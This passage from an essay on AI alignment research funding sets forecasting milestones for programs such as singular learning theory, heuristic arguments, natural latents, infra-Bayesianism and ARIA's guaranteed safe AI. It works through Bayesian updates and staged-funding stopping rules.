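| Singular learning theory | Outsiders use patterning to correct a known fault in a large model, and it beats ordinary influence functions at equal cost | Influence functions or simple reweighting do as well |
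| Heuristic arguments | An automatic method beats sampling on trained networks with a few hundred weights that its designers hadn't seen | ARC still doesn't fully understand one non-trivial example of structure that training creates |
| Natural latents | Different networks trained on data with a known natural latent all encode it where the theorem implies | They don't, or nobody has run the test |
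| Infra-Bayesianism | A second outside group builds an agent that beats a cautious Bayesian one on a problem with traps | The cautious Bayesian does as well, or no second group appears |
| Guaranteed safe AI, 2024 | A learned controller runs part of a real physical system under a verified limit on risk | ARIA's program ends without such a trial |
| Guaranteed safe AI, 2026 | An AI developer relies on a verified component that independent attackers have failed to break | Attackers keep getting in through gaps in the specifications, or no AI developer adopts one |

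Most of these milestones are narrower than the programs' own goals. For example, Timaeus planned to focus in 2025 on techniques that could meaningfully affect the safety of current and near-future frontier models, but didn't say what would count as meaningful. To meet its milestone, singular learning theory still needs a comparison with tools that need fewer resources. More theorems would not meet it. *Patterning in Practice* already cites a proof that, under certain conditions, estimated susceptibilities approach the true ones as the data grows.

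Wu and colleagues conjecture that a mechanistic method can match any estimation procedure if it is given the record of how training or selection produced the weights. They say this would make it possible to estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another without having them play. A proof that no mechanistic method can match even sampling on very deep random networks would be a better reason to lower the forecast for heuristic arguments than a missed deadline.

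ARIA's program ends when these milestones fall due. In 2025, Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall to secure connections across the open internet. ARIA says power grids, water systems and air traffic control now depend on the open internet. If a water company installed such a firewall, the program would have a real success, but the AI safety estimates would rise only slightly. Ammann is considering another call for applications in 2027. A call that paid for learned controllers would be a small point in favor of the 2024 version.

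Forecasters should decide the size of each update before they see the result. Suppose a program has a 30% chance of still being used. If 60% of programs that eventually succeed would reach a given milestone by 2027, and 15% of those that fail would, the likelihood ratio for reaching it is 4. The chance rises to 63% if the program reaches the milestone by then and falls to 17% if it doesn't.

A missed milestone is much weaker evidence about slow work. If a program has a 15% chance of success, and only 20% of eventual successes and 5% of failures would reach the milestone in time, missing it lowers the chance only to about 13%. Natural latents and infra-Bayesianism are roughly in this position.

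### Staged funding and stopping rules

In staged funding, a funder pays for the first part of a project and decides about the rest after seeing the results. Suppose the program with a 30% chance of success needs $10 million. Paying for all of it costs about $33 million per expected success. If the funder instead pays $2 million first and the other $8 million only if the program reaches its milestone on time, the expected cost falls to about $4.3 million, or about $24 million per expected success. But the chance of success falls from 30% to 18%, because 40% of the programs that would have succeeded with full funding reach the milestone late and lose their funding.

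A strict stopping rule therefore suits programs that expect quick answers, as ARC does. For natural latents and infra-Bayesianism, a small, steady grant with a later deadline makes more sense than stopping at the first miss. A funder could also make the next payment depend on someone running the missing experiment, whatever the result. That would help most with natural latents, because the test is cheap and nobody has published such a test.

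Existing grants don't always work this way. The second part of Resolution's money depends on hiring and computing needs, which show whether the organization can grow but not whether its theories work. This is understandable for a group trying many ideas, but its directors could set research milestones for each idea. Resolution also says it will use the money to look for evidence that alignment is hard. A good stopping rule would protect such work by giving a team enough money to write up why its approach failed.

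ARIA's canceled competition shows why funders should write the rule down early. According to ARIA's *TA2 Phase 2 programme solicitation call* (2025), the winning team would have worked from the start of 2026 to the end of 2027 and reported on its progress throughout. Dalrymple had come to expect to choose nobody, but he says it hadn't occurred to him that ARIA could stop the competition. ARIA stopped it only because a colleague asked, "What if we just stop it right now?"
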